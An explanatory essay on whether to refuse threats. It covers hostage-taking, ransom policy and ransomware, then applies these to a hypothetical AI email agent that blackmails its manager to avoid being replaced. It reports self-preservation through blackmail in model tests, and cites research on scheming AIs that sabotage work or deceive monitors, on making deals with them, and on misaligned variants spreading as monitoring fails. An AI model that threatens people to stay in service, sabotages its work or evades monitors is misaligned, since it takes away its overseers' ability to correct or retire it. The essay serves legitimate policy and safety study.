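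Suppose W is $1 million, a is 25% and p is 20%. The kidnapper's best demand is $250,000. He keeps the ransom four times in five, so he collects $200,000 on average, and kidnapping pays unless capture would cost him more than $1 million. If better policing raises p to 50%, his best demand rises to $400,000, because the family is more likely to recover the money and so will pay more. He still collects $200,000 on average, but kidnapping now pays only if capture would cost him less than $400,000.

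The family pays because it makes its decision after the kidnapping, when refusing would put the hostage's life at risk. If it could commit beforehand to paying nothing, the kidnapper would expect only a loss and would not take a hostage. This is the basic case for a no-concessions policy, in which an organisation announces in advance that it won't meet demands backed by threats, though it may still talk to the people who make them. But if a kidnapper took a hostage anyway, a family that kept to the policy would face a one-in-four chance of losing the hostage.

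### When the moment comes

Governments face the same temptation to break their word. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model from that paper in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how often attempts to seize hostages fail. Terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attempt, a seizure that wins concessions or a seizure that wins nothing.

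When the government makes its pledge, it doesn't know who the hostages will be, so it doesn't know how much harm a refusal will do. If terrorists seize someone important enough, refusing may do more harm than giving in, and the government will regret having made the pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that it looks best in advance but not when the time comes to follow it. Sandler and Arce give the example of the Reagan administration, which traded arms for hostages despite the American policy of never negotiating.

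Threateners can take advantage of this. Suppose that giving in does a government 20 units of harm, including the harm from the further kidnappings it would encourage. Refusing does 10 units of harm for most hostages but 50 for a class of schoolchildren. The government will usually keep its pledge, which might deter someone who took hostages at random, but terrorists can choose to seize the schoolchildren. The q in the formula is the chance that this particular target gives in to this particular threat. A government that refuses 95% of demands may deter very little if terrorists can tell which 5% it will grant.

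Sandler and Arce conclude that a government would need to limit its own discretion, for example through a constitutional amendment or severe punishment for officials who give in. Lapan and Sandler also examined the damage to a government's reputation when it faces hostage-takers repeatedly. Even a successful policy has a drawback, because any restraint strong enough to work will also hold in the rare case where giving in would have been better.

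Protection can make up for some lack of firmness. Suppose the colleague with a grudge has to search the manager's mailbox for something to use against her, and he risks the loss L on every attempt, whether or not he finds anything. If he finds something half the time, the threshold in the first example rises from 25% to 33%. If he finds something one time in ten, the threshold reaches 100%, so he would gain nothing on average even if she always gave in. The company may find it easier to limit who can open her mailbox than to convince everyone that she will never give in.

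### Giving in at random

Refusing has bad consequences when someone makes a threat anyway, so some writers have looked for a policy that gives in occasionally without making threats worthwhile. The best-known proposal, from a novel by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything.

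*Probabilistic Negotiation* explains the idea with an example in which two players split $10. If the proposer wants $6 instead of a fair $5, the other player should accept slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then averages just under $5, which is less than a fair offer would have brought. The other player still gets $4 most of the time, whereas a player who rejected every unfair split would get nothing.

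Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the idea to threats. In the first example the threshold was 25%, so the manager could give in at random 24% of the time. A committed threatener would then lose slightly on average. If someone threatened her anyway, perhaps by miscalculating, she would still have about a one-in-four chance of keeping the letters private.

To decide how often to give in, the target needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If she gives in 24% of the time to the anonymous sender, whose threshold is 1%, she makes threats very profitable. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all.

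Another difficulty is that the threatener can repeat a refused threat instead of carrying it out. If she draws a new number each time, the chance that she gives in at least once in four attempts is about 67%. She could refuse to consider any later demand after refusing the first, but commenters on Samin's essay pointed out that this causes trouble in ordinary bargaining, where the other side may have an honest reason to return with a better offer. But if she would still accept a fair split after rejecting an unfair one, a proposer can first demand $9, which she accepts about half the time, and ask for $5 if she refuses, averaging about $7.

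The threatener also has to believe that the target really is choosing at random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told his boss how likely he was to stay in his job after each possible performance rating, including a 90% chance after an average one. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss did not watch the roll and had declined his offer to make it verifiable. One commenter warned that in a workplace less used to calculating risks, the scheme could damage his colleagues' trust in him.

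In *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, one participant argues that if the proposer can't predict the response perfectly, turning down $2 just loses $2 and won't bring better offers later. Another replies that in a repeated game the proposer only needs to predict about as well as a human. The reply seems right for people who deal with each other often, but it doesn't help much with a stranger who makes one threat.

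The most serious objection applies to fixed refusal as well as to random concessions. The target wants to commit to refusing regardless of what the threatener has committed to, which would make threats pointless, but the threatener wants to commit to carrying out threats regardless of the target's policy, which would make refusing pointless. Whoever commits first, and makes the other side see it, has the advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner even if each side can predict the other perfectly. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* he finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

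Plain refusal is probably the better rule for most organisations. Random concessions save little when the threshold is low, and outsiders who hear that a company gave in will not know that it used a random number to decide.

### What deterrence assumes

Refusal deters threats only if the threatener knows about the policy, believes it and acts on expected gains.

A policy of refusing can't deter a threatener who hasn't heard of it. Schelling noted that someone who cannot receive messages has an advantage in bargaining, because he can't be deterred from committing himself by news that the other side has already done so. To stake its reputation on refusing, a target also has to let others see whether it gives in. A company that refuses a demand and tells no one may have done the right thing, but future threateners won't know that it refused.

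Convincing the threatener is harder, since every target has a reason to say that it will never give in, whether or not this is true. The threatener will look at what the target has done before and at whether anyone can still make an exception.

A threatener who acts on expected gains would make fewer threats if he gained less from them. Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may take hostages even if it fully believes the government's pledge not to give in, because it gains publicity or martyrdom when the government refuses. A threat may also come from something that makes no choices. Samin imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it, and says that a target should treat it like any other threatener, because giving in to stones encourages people to throw more of them. A commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a rolling boulder. Samin agreed about natural boulders,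 since they would roll into the road just as often if every driver refused to swerve. A threat from an AI system could resemble either the stone or the boulder, depending on whether the system or the people who build it respond to how targets behave.

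## What happened when governments refused to pay hostage-takers?

Since 1973 the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold Americans hostage, and Britain has a similar one. Several other European governments say they refuse too, but secretly pay ransoms. Researchers can use this difference as a rough test of whether refusing discourages later threats. There is fairly good evidence that hostages are more likely to come home if their government pays, but researchers disagree about whether refusing protects other people from being kidnapped.

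### The Khartoum siege

On 1 March 1973, eight gunmen from Black September, a Palestinian militant group, stormed a reception at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum, Sudan. They took ten people hostage, including the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, and his deputy, George Curtis Moore. According to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), by Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, the gunmen demanded the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert F. Kennedy, as well as Palestinians held in Israel and members of a German terrorist group.

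The United States was willing to talk and sent a senior diplomat to Khartoum. But when a reporter asked President Nixon about the demand for Sirhan at a press conference the next day, he said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The gunmen heard his answer on the news. Hours later they killed Noel, Moore and a Belgian diplomat, Guy Eid.

According to Jenkins, this policy began as Nixon's reply to a question about one prisoner and became the general rule. The government never weighed it against other options. The gunmen had already taken their hostages, so the reply came too late to deter them. Nobody knows whether they would have spared the three men if Nixon had been vaguer.

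Until then, the United States had expected the host country to do whatever was needed to free a kidnapped diplomat. When guerrillas in Brazil seized the American ambassador in 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to get him back. Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico and the Dominican Republic later made similar exchanges with quiet American approval. In 1970, Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser. American officials urged Uruguay to negotiate and even considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but the kidnappers killed him.

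Jenkins concludes that the United States originally refused to pay so that host governments would not leave it to American officials to deal with the kidnappers. Deterrence became the main justification later.

### What the American rule forbids

In 2014 the terrorist group ISIS murdered several American hostages in Syria, and some of their families criticized the government's handling of the cases. President Obama ordered a review, which led to the *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (2015). Under the directive, the government denies hostage-takers "ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes, or other acts of concession."

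A government that refuses to pay hostage-takers may still talk to them, directly or through intermediaries, and may help a family to do so. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) presents this as the first clear statement that "no concessions" does not mean "no communication". American diplomats had drawn the same distinction for decades. When guerrillas in Turkey kidnapped four American airmen in 1971, the United States backed the Turkish government's refusal to pay, but its embassy used the press to reach the kidnappers. Talking can also help the police. In kidnappings inside the United States, the FBI often assists families who pay and uses what it learns from the exchange to find the kidnappers.

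The rule has never applied to families or companies. Officials had warned at least two families of ISIS hostages that they could be prosecuted for paying a ransom, but in 2015 the Justice Department said it did not intend to prosecute. According to the website War on the Rocks, Americans may legally pay kidnappers who do not belong to a US-designated foreign terrorist organisation, and they routinely do.

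When one government refuses to make a concession, another can make it instead. In 1985 hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some of them during the negotiations, claiming that this had nothing to do with the hijacking, and another 700 after the last hostages were free. Because Israel had released the prisoners, the United States could say that it had conceded almost nothing itself.

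Soldiers are another exception. In 2014 the United States exchanged five Taliban leaders for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, weeks before the public learned that the government had refused to pay a ransom for the journalist James Foley. In RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Jenkins defends the difference by arguing that armies at war have always exchanged prisoners and that an exchange gives the enemy no money. He accepts that this looks inconsistent to outsiders. Those outsiders would include kidnappers deciding whether to believe the American policy.

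The largest exception to the directive is that it does not apply once a foreign government confirms that it is holding an American. This is now the usual situation. Richards (2026), in *Bringing Americans Home*, counted at least 74 Americans unjustly held abroad at some point in 2025. Of these, 66 were held by states, which American law calls wrongful detention, and only 8 were hostages. That year 34 of the 74 came home, 15 of them through prisoner exchanges, a concession the directive rules out for hostage-takers.

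It is hard to tell whether these exchanges have encouraged more detentions. Venezuela released all the Americans it was wrongfully holding at the end of 2023, then seized 16 more between August 2024 and January 2025. But Richards counted only 14 new cases worldwide in 2025, down from 27 the year before, even though releases were at their highest in 22 years. That fall may not be real, because families and officials often report cases late. The first count for 2024 was 7, and it rose to 27 as more information came in.

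American policy towards these states now relies more on punishment than on refusal. CSIS's *Combating State Hostage Taking and Wrongful Detention* (2025) recommends fewer prisoner exchanges and a published ranking of offending countries, with sanctions that the government would lift if a country improved. The White House's *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad*, an executive order from September 2025, created a similar list of "state sponsors of wrongful detention". In the threat game, sanctions harm a state that takes a prisoner, so they might deter it even if it still expects to win something.

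### What European governments do

In June 2013 the leaders of the G8, which included France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States, publicly rejected ransom payments to terrorists. France paid ISIS the following year, according to *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the American think tank New America. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay in favour of paying, cites a New York Times investigation which found that European governments had supplied much of the at least $125 million that al-Qaeda and its affiliates earned from kidnapping. Most of those governments denied paying.

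Jenkins gives a political reason for paying quietly, which is that a long hostage crisis can bring down a government. Many people believe that the captivity of American embassy staff in Tehran contributed to President Carter's defeat in the 1980 election. A secret payment ends the crisis before it does much damage. A government that publicly rejects ransoms while paying them also avoids advertising that it will pay, although the kidnappers it pays will know.

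France tried to become stricter in 2010, paying fewer ransoms and attempting more rescues. New America found that 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths between 2001 and 2016 came after this change, and it blames the new approach. The figure does not isolate the effect of refusing to pay, because five of those hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for attempted or threatened raids.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

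*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best statistical evidence against paying. It covers kidnappings by terrorists from 1978 to 2013 and divides the victims' countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for conceding. Eight of those ten were also in the European Union group.

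They model kidnappings as random events with some average rate, and look for dates when that rate changed. They then estimate how much past concessions to kidnappers raised the later rate. For 2001 to 2013, these concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period from 1978, the range was 26% to 57%. In an earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (2009), Brandt and Sandler also found that past concessions were the strongest influence on later kidnappings.

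Sandler put the result more simply in a university press release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016). He said that kidnappers will take roughly one more hostage for each one a government frees by giving in.

As Jenkins reports it, the 87% figure is the increase that the United States and Britain avoided by more consistently refusing to pay after 2001, not a comparison between countries that pay and countries that don't. It is an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy, so nobody can check it by counting victims. It is also compatible with Americans remaining the most frequent targets, which Sandler expected whatever their government did.

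Jenkins is more doubtful. When he and his colleagues at RAND studied hostage cases in the 1970s, they found little connection between a government's policy on concessions and whether kidnappings continued. Brazil gave in to kidnappers, Uruguay refused, and in Argentina the government refused but companies paid. Yet kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the middle of the decade, apparently because the authorities had crushed the groups responsible, often with great brutality.

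Later counts did not change his mind. A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped from 1970 to 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, which one would not expect if the 1973 policy had been a strong deterrent. The database also lists 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans, so the two countries with the firmest policies top the list.

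Jenkins thinks that conceding encourages kidnappers, though he describes himself as on "soft ground". After Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, guerrillas there won the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador that December. In Argentina, ransom demands on companies rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. During the Reagan administration's arms-for-hostages deals, kidnappers in Lebanon seized more hostages while releasing others.

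This asymmetry makes sense if kidnappers notice payments more readily than refusals, since a ransom gives a group money and confirms that kidnapping works.

New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. It used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorist, militant and pirate groups between 2001 and 2016. The largest numbers came from the United States (225), Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137).

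It did find that hostages' fates differed greatly by nationality. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) were freed, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Kidnappers murdered 90 of the Western hostages in the database, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons.

Jihadist groups' particular hostility to the United States and Britain might also explain this. Both countries were fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the groups might have killed more American and British citizens whatever the ransom policy. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from West Point, the American military academy, which found that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6% of theirs. British policy was the same in both cases, although private ransoms may account for some of the difference.

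But hostility cannot easily explain the French results. The West Point researchers noted that jihadists viewed France much as they viewed the United States, yet released far more French hostages. The contrast is sharpest among the hostages ISIS held in Syria, where it released 14 of 16 continental Europeans, while all four Americans died. The numbers are tiny, but the captors and the place were the same, and willingness to pay probably explains a large part of the difference.

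### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Suppose kidnappers take 20 Americans and 10 Swedes a year, and would take 35 Americans if the US government started paying. Refusing would prevent 15 kidnappings a year, yet a table of victims by nationality would show more victims from the country that refuses. Americans may top such tables because so many work abroad, or because of their country's foreign policy. New America's comparison cannot rule this out because it does not adjust for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach.

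Brandt and colleagues avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time, but some of the later kidnappings they attribute to concessions might have happened anyway. A growing kidnapping group in a country with weak police will probably win more concessions and also take more hostages.

Secret payments affect every study. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which Brandt and colleagues' data show a concession, whoever made it.

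| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for conceding | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even the countries known for conceding appear to have done so in fewer than a quarter of cases. Either they refused far more often than their reputation suggests, or the data miss many payments. Some cases are impossible to classify. In 2014, Qatar negotiated the release of Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist held by al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid, but Qatar had reportedly arranged ransoms for Europeans before. A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when President Trump said the United States had given Russia nothing for the release of an American, and ABC News' *Trump says US gave Russia nothing to free an American*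 (2026) called the reality "more complicated".

Kidnappers also take whoever is available. The West Point study found that nationality affected what happened to hostages but not who became one, and that many victims were taken because they happened to be nearby. In some countries, criminal gangs seize people and sell them to terrorists, who then decide how to use them. A gang that learns a victim's nationality only after the kidnapping cannot choose victims based on differences between French and American policies.

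If so, a ransom from one government puts every country's citizens at risk. A gang that has received French money for one foreigner has more reason to seize another, who may be American. Comparing nationalities would then show no effect of paying, even if payments motivated the kidnappings. The West Point researchers allowed for this possibility.

Some kidnappers do not want money, so a government's refusal does not deprive them of what they want. *Four Myths About Ransoms* gives the example of Hervé Gourdel, a Frenchman whose captors killed him in a video denouncing the coalition against ISIS, although France was widely thought to pay ransoms. Others want publicity, or hold hostages as shields against bombing. Jenkins suspects that some make demands they know a government will reject so that they can blame it for the killing.

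Kidnappings of foreigners are rare. The American total averages about eight a year, so one large incident or the collapse of one group can look like the effect of a policy. Other changes also happened at the same time. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* notes that embassy takeovers declined as governments became more resistant to demands, but also as they fortified their embassies.

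The evidence supports a weaker claim than governments usually make. Paying probably does encourage some further kidnapping, especially where kidnappers run little risk of arrest. Announcing a refusal to pay has not visibly protected Americans and has probably made captivity more dangerous for them. Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations has done more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions.

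### Other reasons to refuse

Even if refusing to pay deters nobody, governments can have other good reasons to refuse, such as keeping money from the kidnappers. James Foley's kidnappers reportedly asked for $132 million, more than 200 times what the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda. Withholding that money limits what the group can do next, whether or not it knew about the policy beforehand. How much this matters depends on the group's other income. New America considers ransoms for Westerners only a minor source of money for ISIS, and argues that governments could cut off its funds in ways that don't lead to hostages' deaths.

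Another reason to refuse is to keep decisions with the people responsible for them. If a government frees a convicted assassin because gunmen demand it, the gunmen have overruled a court. Jenkins asks whether elected officials or terrorists would then be running the country. A refusal achieves this at once, even if the same gunmen try again the next day.

The aims of denying kidnappers money, keeping them from influencing government decisions, and deterring future kidnappings can conflict. When a third country pays on a government's behalf, the government keeps its policy intact but the kidnappers still get the money. A prisoner exchange gives them no money but lets them influence who stays in prison. A government can withhold money or protect its decisions without telling anyone, but it has to publicize its policy to deter kidnappers.

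The aims also do not all apply equally to the email agent that threatens its manager. The agent is not asking for money, so the company has no funds to withhold, though a demand for wider file access would be a demand for another kind of resource. The third aim applies more directly, because a manager who cancels the replacement in response to the threat has let the agent decide whether the company keeps using the agent.

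### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, which resembles the email agent's threat more closely than kidnapping does. A victim who pays for silence gets less than a family that pays for a hostage's release, because the gang can keep a copy of the files. After police seized the LockBit gang's servers in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported finding data from victims who had already paid.

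Some governments have banned public bodies from paying ransomware attackers. North Carolina did so in 2021 and forbade its agencies to communicate with the attackers, which is stricter than the federal policy on hostages. Florida banned payments in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other businesses to notify it before paying.

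Other rules allow payment but require victims to report it. Since May 2025, Australian businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have had 72 hours to report a ransomware payment to the government. A 2022 US law sets a 24-hour limit for critical infrastructure, but the agency writing the detailed rules postponed them until 2026.

Ransomware victims have become much less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that handles such cases, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, but only 25% in late 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The Australian and British measures cannot have caused most of this decline, because it came before them. Better backups and police action against the gangs are more likely causes.

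It is less clear that lower payments have led to fewer attacks. Gangs named more victims on their websites in 2025 than in 2024, but they mainly name organisations that have not paid, so the count can rise without more attacks if more victims refuse. Attackers also often break in wherever they find a weakness and learn only later whose systems they have entered, much as kidnappers seize any foreigner they can. A ban that covers only one state's agencies may therefore do little to protect those agencies.

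Italy and Colombia also outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground and turn victims into criminals. A partial ban may also push criminals toward targets it doesn't cover. When Argentina's government refused to deal with kidnappers in the 1970s, the kidnappers started taking company executives instead, and a ban limited to public bodies could give ransomware gangs a similar reason to focus on private firms.

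## Does a no-concessions rule make sense against an AI system?

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers hope to discourage the next kidnapping. An operator that refuses an AI system's demand usually risks less than those governments do, but has less reason to expect that refusing will discourage future threats.

### How an AI system differs from a kidnapper

The largest difference from a kidnapping is how much control the target has. A kidnapper keeps the hostage where the police can't easily go, whereas the email agent works through accounts that the insurance company owns. If the company cuts off the agent's mail access in time, the manager can refuse with little risk. Refusing is riskier if the agent has already copied the clinic letters elsewhere, or if the manager can't pause the agent herself and is too embarrassed to ask someone who can.

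An operator who controls the system can also block harmful actions instead of trying to deter them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared blocking crimes with punishing them in a simulated town, where agents running on xAI's Grok could steal, attack one another and burn buildings. When software checked each action first, it refused 341 crimes over 18 runs and none took effect. When the town punished crimes afterwards, the offenders kept committing them. In one study, the median gap between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was an hour of game time.

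Nearly all of those punishments went to one agent whose prompt had set it up as a troublemaker, and the researchers had designed the blocking system themselves. Other agents committed fewer crimes when proof was more certain. So the study is weak evidence that AI systems in general ignore punishment, but it illustrates well why an operator that can take away an agent's access shouldn't rely on punishment instead.

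The existence of many copies weakens the case for a no-concessions rule in one way and strengthens it in another. A gang that wins a ransom remembers it, but an AI agent often starts each job with no memory of the others. If the manager gives in on Wednesday, copies of the same model at other companies will have no record of it, so her concession does less to encourage further threats than paying a gang's ransom would. But the copies share the same dispositions, so whatever led this one to threaten her may lead others to make threats in similar circumstances.

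Later models may learn about the outcome from their training data, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI becomes partly self-fulfilling because developers train new models on it. A widely told story about an agent that saved itself by blackmail could therefore influence later models. This is a reason not to give in, and it also gives operators a way to make a policy of refusal known. But any story about a refusal has to describe the threat, and a model might learn the threat more readily than the refusal.

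An agent that the company will replace on Friday also has almost nothing to lose by making a threat, since the company can't dismiss it, fine it or send it to prison. In the threat game, only near-certain refusal would deter such an agent. This is a reason not to rely on deterrence, but it doesn't support giving in.

Giving in to an AI system also achieves less than giving in to a kidnapper. Paying a ransom often brings a hostage home, but the manager, like a ransomware victim, would get only a promise of silence that she couldn't check. Even a sincere promise might not bind the same agent under new instructions, let alone another copy. The agent is demanding to stay in service, so granting the demand would also leave it with access to her email, where it could threaten her again.

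### If the threat is only a pattern

Deterrence works on a threatener that weighs what it might gain. Kutasov and colleagues explain the 2025 blackmail as models continuing a familiar kind of story about AI characters, which makes it doubtful that the models were weighing gains. According to The Next Web (2026), the test resembled stories in the training data, and "the pattern fired." If so, the email agent would send the same message to a manager who had never given in to a threat, and the company's reputation for refusing would make no difference.

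*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents the opposite case. It describes an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc they own, which it can buy or steal. If people would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it, they have reason to punish, and the AI can work this out. Buying is then the better option for the AI, so even this AI obeys the law. The argument assumes that the AI can't escape punishment and that it compares outcomes before acting. The second assumption is false if the pattern explanation is right.

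Experiments on recent models give mixed results. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let a model either keep a small reward or give it up to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. He varied the size of that reward and the model's share of the team's reward, and calculated the point at which giving up the small reward would start to benefit the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never gave it up just below that point and always did just above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 switched almost as sharply.

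Claude Fable 5 paid in about 98% of the cases where paying would leave it worse off, even though it had understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes gave priority to protecting the other agent. At least some models do respond closely to incentives when a prompt states them in numbers, but an agent reading office mail has no such numbers.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used models to repeat an experiment in which people contributed tokens. The models responded less to punishment than people did. When players could punish each other, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the models' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

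These experiments concern rewards and punishments, and a policy of refusal is neither. A more direct test would run the blackmail scenario with and without a company notice in the mailbox stating that nobody grants demands backed by threats. If the notice made blackmail rarer, an operator could use that result whether the notice worked by making blackmail look pointless or by making the scene less like a thriller.

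### Reasons to refuse without deterrence

Refusing might reduce threats even if no AI system weighs the consequences of making them, because people decide which systems stay in use. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a simple model of this selection, in which variants of an AI multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Well-behaved variants give a share of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones keep everything unless monitors catch them and confiscate part of it. Misaligned variants spread only if they lose less to confiscation, on average, than well-behaved variants give away. If well-behaved variants give away 10% and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, confiscating a fifth of each caught variant's resources is enough to stop the spread.

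The monitors in this model may be AI systems from the same population. If so, detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common, and past a tipping point those variants take over. This doesn't require any variant to foresee the penalty. A manager who cancels the replacement because of a threat selects in the wrong direction, since she keeps a system she would otherwise have retired.

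Refusing also leaves the decision with the people responsible for it, as it does when a government refuses hostage-takers' demands. This reason applies just as strongly if the AI system is only mindlessly continuing a story when it makes the threat.

A person may also be behind the threat, such as a colleague with a grudge or an outsider who has planted instructions. The ordinary argument for deterrence still applies to such people, because they weigh what they could gain. If the company refused threats from people but gave in to threats from software, anyone with a demand would have a reason to send it through the agent.

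The case for an absolute rule is weaker, however. A government may accept harm to one hostage to protect future ones. If refusing an AI system protects nobody in future, the operator has less reason to accept the immediate harm. Suppose an agent that controls medical equipment makes a credible threat against a patient, and nobody can cut it off for ten minutes. Telling it that the shutdown is on hold for those ten minutes seems plainly right. The exception should cover only a delay while staff remove the agent's access, because people who make threats would try to use any wider one.

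### Deals made before any threat

If operators refuse to make concessions, a system pursuing a goal has no cooperative way to achieve it. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Peter Salib, the law professor who wrote about the blackmail simulations, warns, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Some researchers therefore want developers to offer AI systems deals before any threat occurs.

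Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how a developer could make deals with AI systems that secretly work against it but aren't yet powerful enough to take control. The developer would donate money to a foundation charged with pursuing the AI's interests, since an AI can't sign a contract or own property. In return, the AI might demonstrate how it could deceive its monitors, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

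Such a system might accept a modest offer because its alternatives are poor. It expects a more capable model to replace it soon, and it can't count on that model sharing its goals. The email agent has little to lose by making a threat because it is about to be replaced, and that could also make the offer attractive.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic ran the best-known trial of the idea, described in Transformer. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. Some versions also offered money for causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But money had no more effect than a promise to pass the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The offer also gave the model permission to object, which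 may account for much of the result. Even so, the trial suggests that a cheap way of hearing objections could achieve most of what payment would.

### Telling a model when it can believe an offer

A model has good reason to doubt any offer, because its developer controls nearly everything it sees and often puts it in invented situations, including the blackmail test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers never fake an offer of a deal. It also suggests that they choose a particular string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. If a model harmed its own interests by helping them, they would compensate it, especially if they had deceived it. Developers could still run honeypot evaluations, as long as they included neither the string nor a fake offer.

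Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops this into rules a company could adopt. A pair of tags would mark statements that the company guarantees to be true. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and software would remove them from customers' messages so a customer couldn't pass off a lie as a guarantee. A compliance officer would review every recorded use and publish a report each quarter.

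The policy has two exceptions. False statements could appear between the tags in pretraining data, since people will write all sorts of things about the policy online. The company could also test some models with false tagged statements if it had trained those models not to trust the tags. It would save the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the systems it deployed, along with records of when it had deceived a model, so that it could compensate the models later.

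Redwood Research hopes that public discussion of such promises will enter the training data of later models, which may judge that so much material would be hard to fake. This would take years of consistent behaviour and is mostly a job for developers. An insurance company that rents a model can't train it to recognise tags, but the company can avoid making false promises in its instructions.

### What could go wrong with deals

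Even a model that believes an offer is real may doubt that people will honour it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that an AI has no legal protection if people later take back what they gave it. The operator has a similar problem, because it can't check many of the things it would want from the AI in return. The essay therefore favours small deals that both sides can complete at once. For example, if the email agent revealed where it had stored a hidden copy of the letters, the company could check that location, but it couldn't verify a promise never to use them.

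It's also unclear who the other party to a deal would be. An agreement with one copy of a model may have no effect on the next. The *Taxonomy* sets a low minimum for deals. An AI is eligible if it behaves better when people offer one and if its behaviour depends on whether they follow through. Ants fail the second condition, because someone can lure them with honey, take the honey away and lure them again the next day. A model that threatens people only because a scene resembles a story might fail it too. But an offer is also part of the text the model reads, so it could change what the model writes next even if the model doesn't weigh it.

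Some deals with an AI system would be bad. As Transformer notes, rewarding a model for confessing to past schemes could teach it to scheme and save the evidence to trade later. The AI could also end up worse off, since a developer that learns of its hidden aims may retrain it or decline to deploy it. In other cases, the developer might reward a system that had never hidden anything.

The most awkward problem is that a deal can amount to paying protection money. Redwood Research includes an end to sabotage among the things a developer might buy, and what the developer has to offer depends partly on what the AI could do without a deal. An AI that could do more damage could ask for more, even if it never mentioned the damage. Yet a system that stops sabotaging its operator is only doing what its assigned task and permissions already required. Operators would do better to pay for something extra,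 such as information about a flaw, and to treat any request for payment in return for not causing harm as a threat.

### Anthropic's promises to retired models

One developer, Anthropic, has already made a unilateral offer of sorts. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about later models, though it didn't promise to act on them.

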